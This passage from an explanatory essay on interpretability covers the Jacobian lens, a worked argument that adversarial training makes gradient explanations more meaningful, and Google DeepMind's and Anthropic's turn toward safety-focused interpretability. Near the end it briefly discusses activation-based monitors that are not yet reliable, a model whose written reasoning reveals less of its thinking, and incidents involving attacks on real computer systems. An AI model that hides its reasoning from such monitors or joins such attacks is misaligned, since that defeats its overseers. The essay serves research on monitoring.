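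Another tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a layer's activations make more likely later in the text. It averages estimates from many positions, some of them very noisy. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. This version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a filter that favours sensible-looking words could remove unfamiliar features along with the noise.

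### Do better explanations require different training?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that explanations both faithful to a model and meaningful to people require training the model differently. They supported this with a mathematical analysis of two classes whose inputs follow bell curves. Suppose each input has two independent values. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two values are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best linear classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A gradient map would highlight the second value, even though the classes differ ten times more in the first. The map is faithful to the classifier but doesn't match the difference a person would notice.

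In their analysis, adversarial training replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where stronger perturbations correspond to a smaller λ. With λ = 2, the variances become about 1.87 and 0.58, and the weights about 0.54 and 0.17. The first value now counts for more, so the gradient map is closer to the visible difference. The improvement comes from changing the classifier, since the method of explanation is the same.

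This supports their claim when an explanation must cover everything the network uses in terms people can recognise. The claim is too strong if "meaningful" also includes explanations that people can understand and test without seeing the pattern themselves, such as the list of 10,000 pixel weights. And a repair may need only part of the explanation, as with the model that answered in Russian.

Changing how a network is trained also solves only part of the problem. Adversarial training made metamers only partly recognisable, and it lowered accuracy on normal medical images. Training that favours local features may make them easier to locate, as the results for DINOv3 suggest, but a feature confined to a small area can still be hard to name.

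### From complete explanations to safety work

Two leading interpretability teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability" (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments. Joshi and colleagues respond that success in those experiments doesn't by itself show when a method will work elsewhere, and that researchers need causal analysis to find out.

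Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

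Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people may learn less from reading its written reasoning, and developers have more need for tools that inspect its activations. Recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have also increased demand for investigations into the reasoning behind a model's actions.

The team found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but it has made more progress translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
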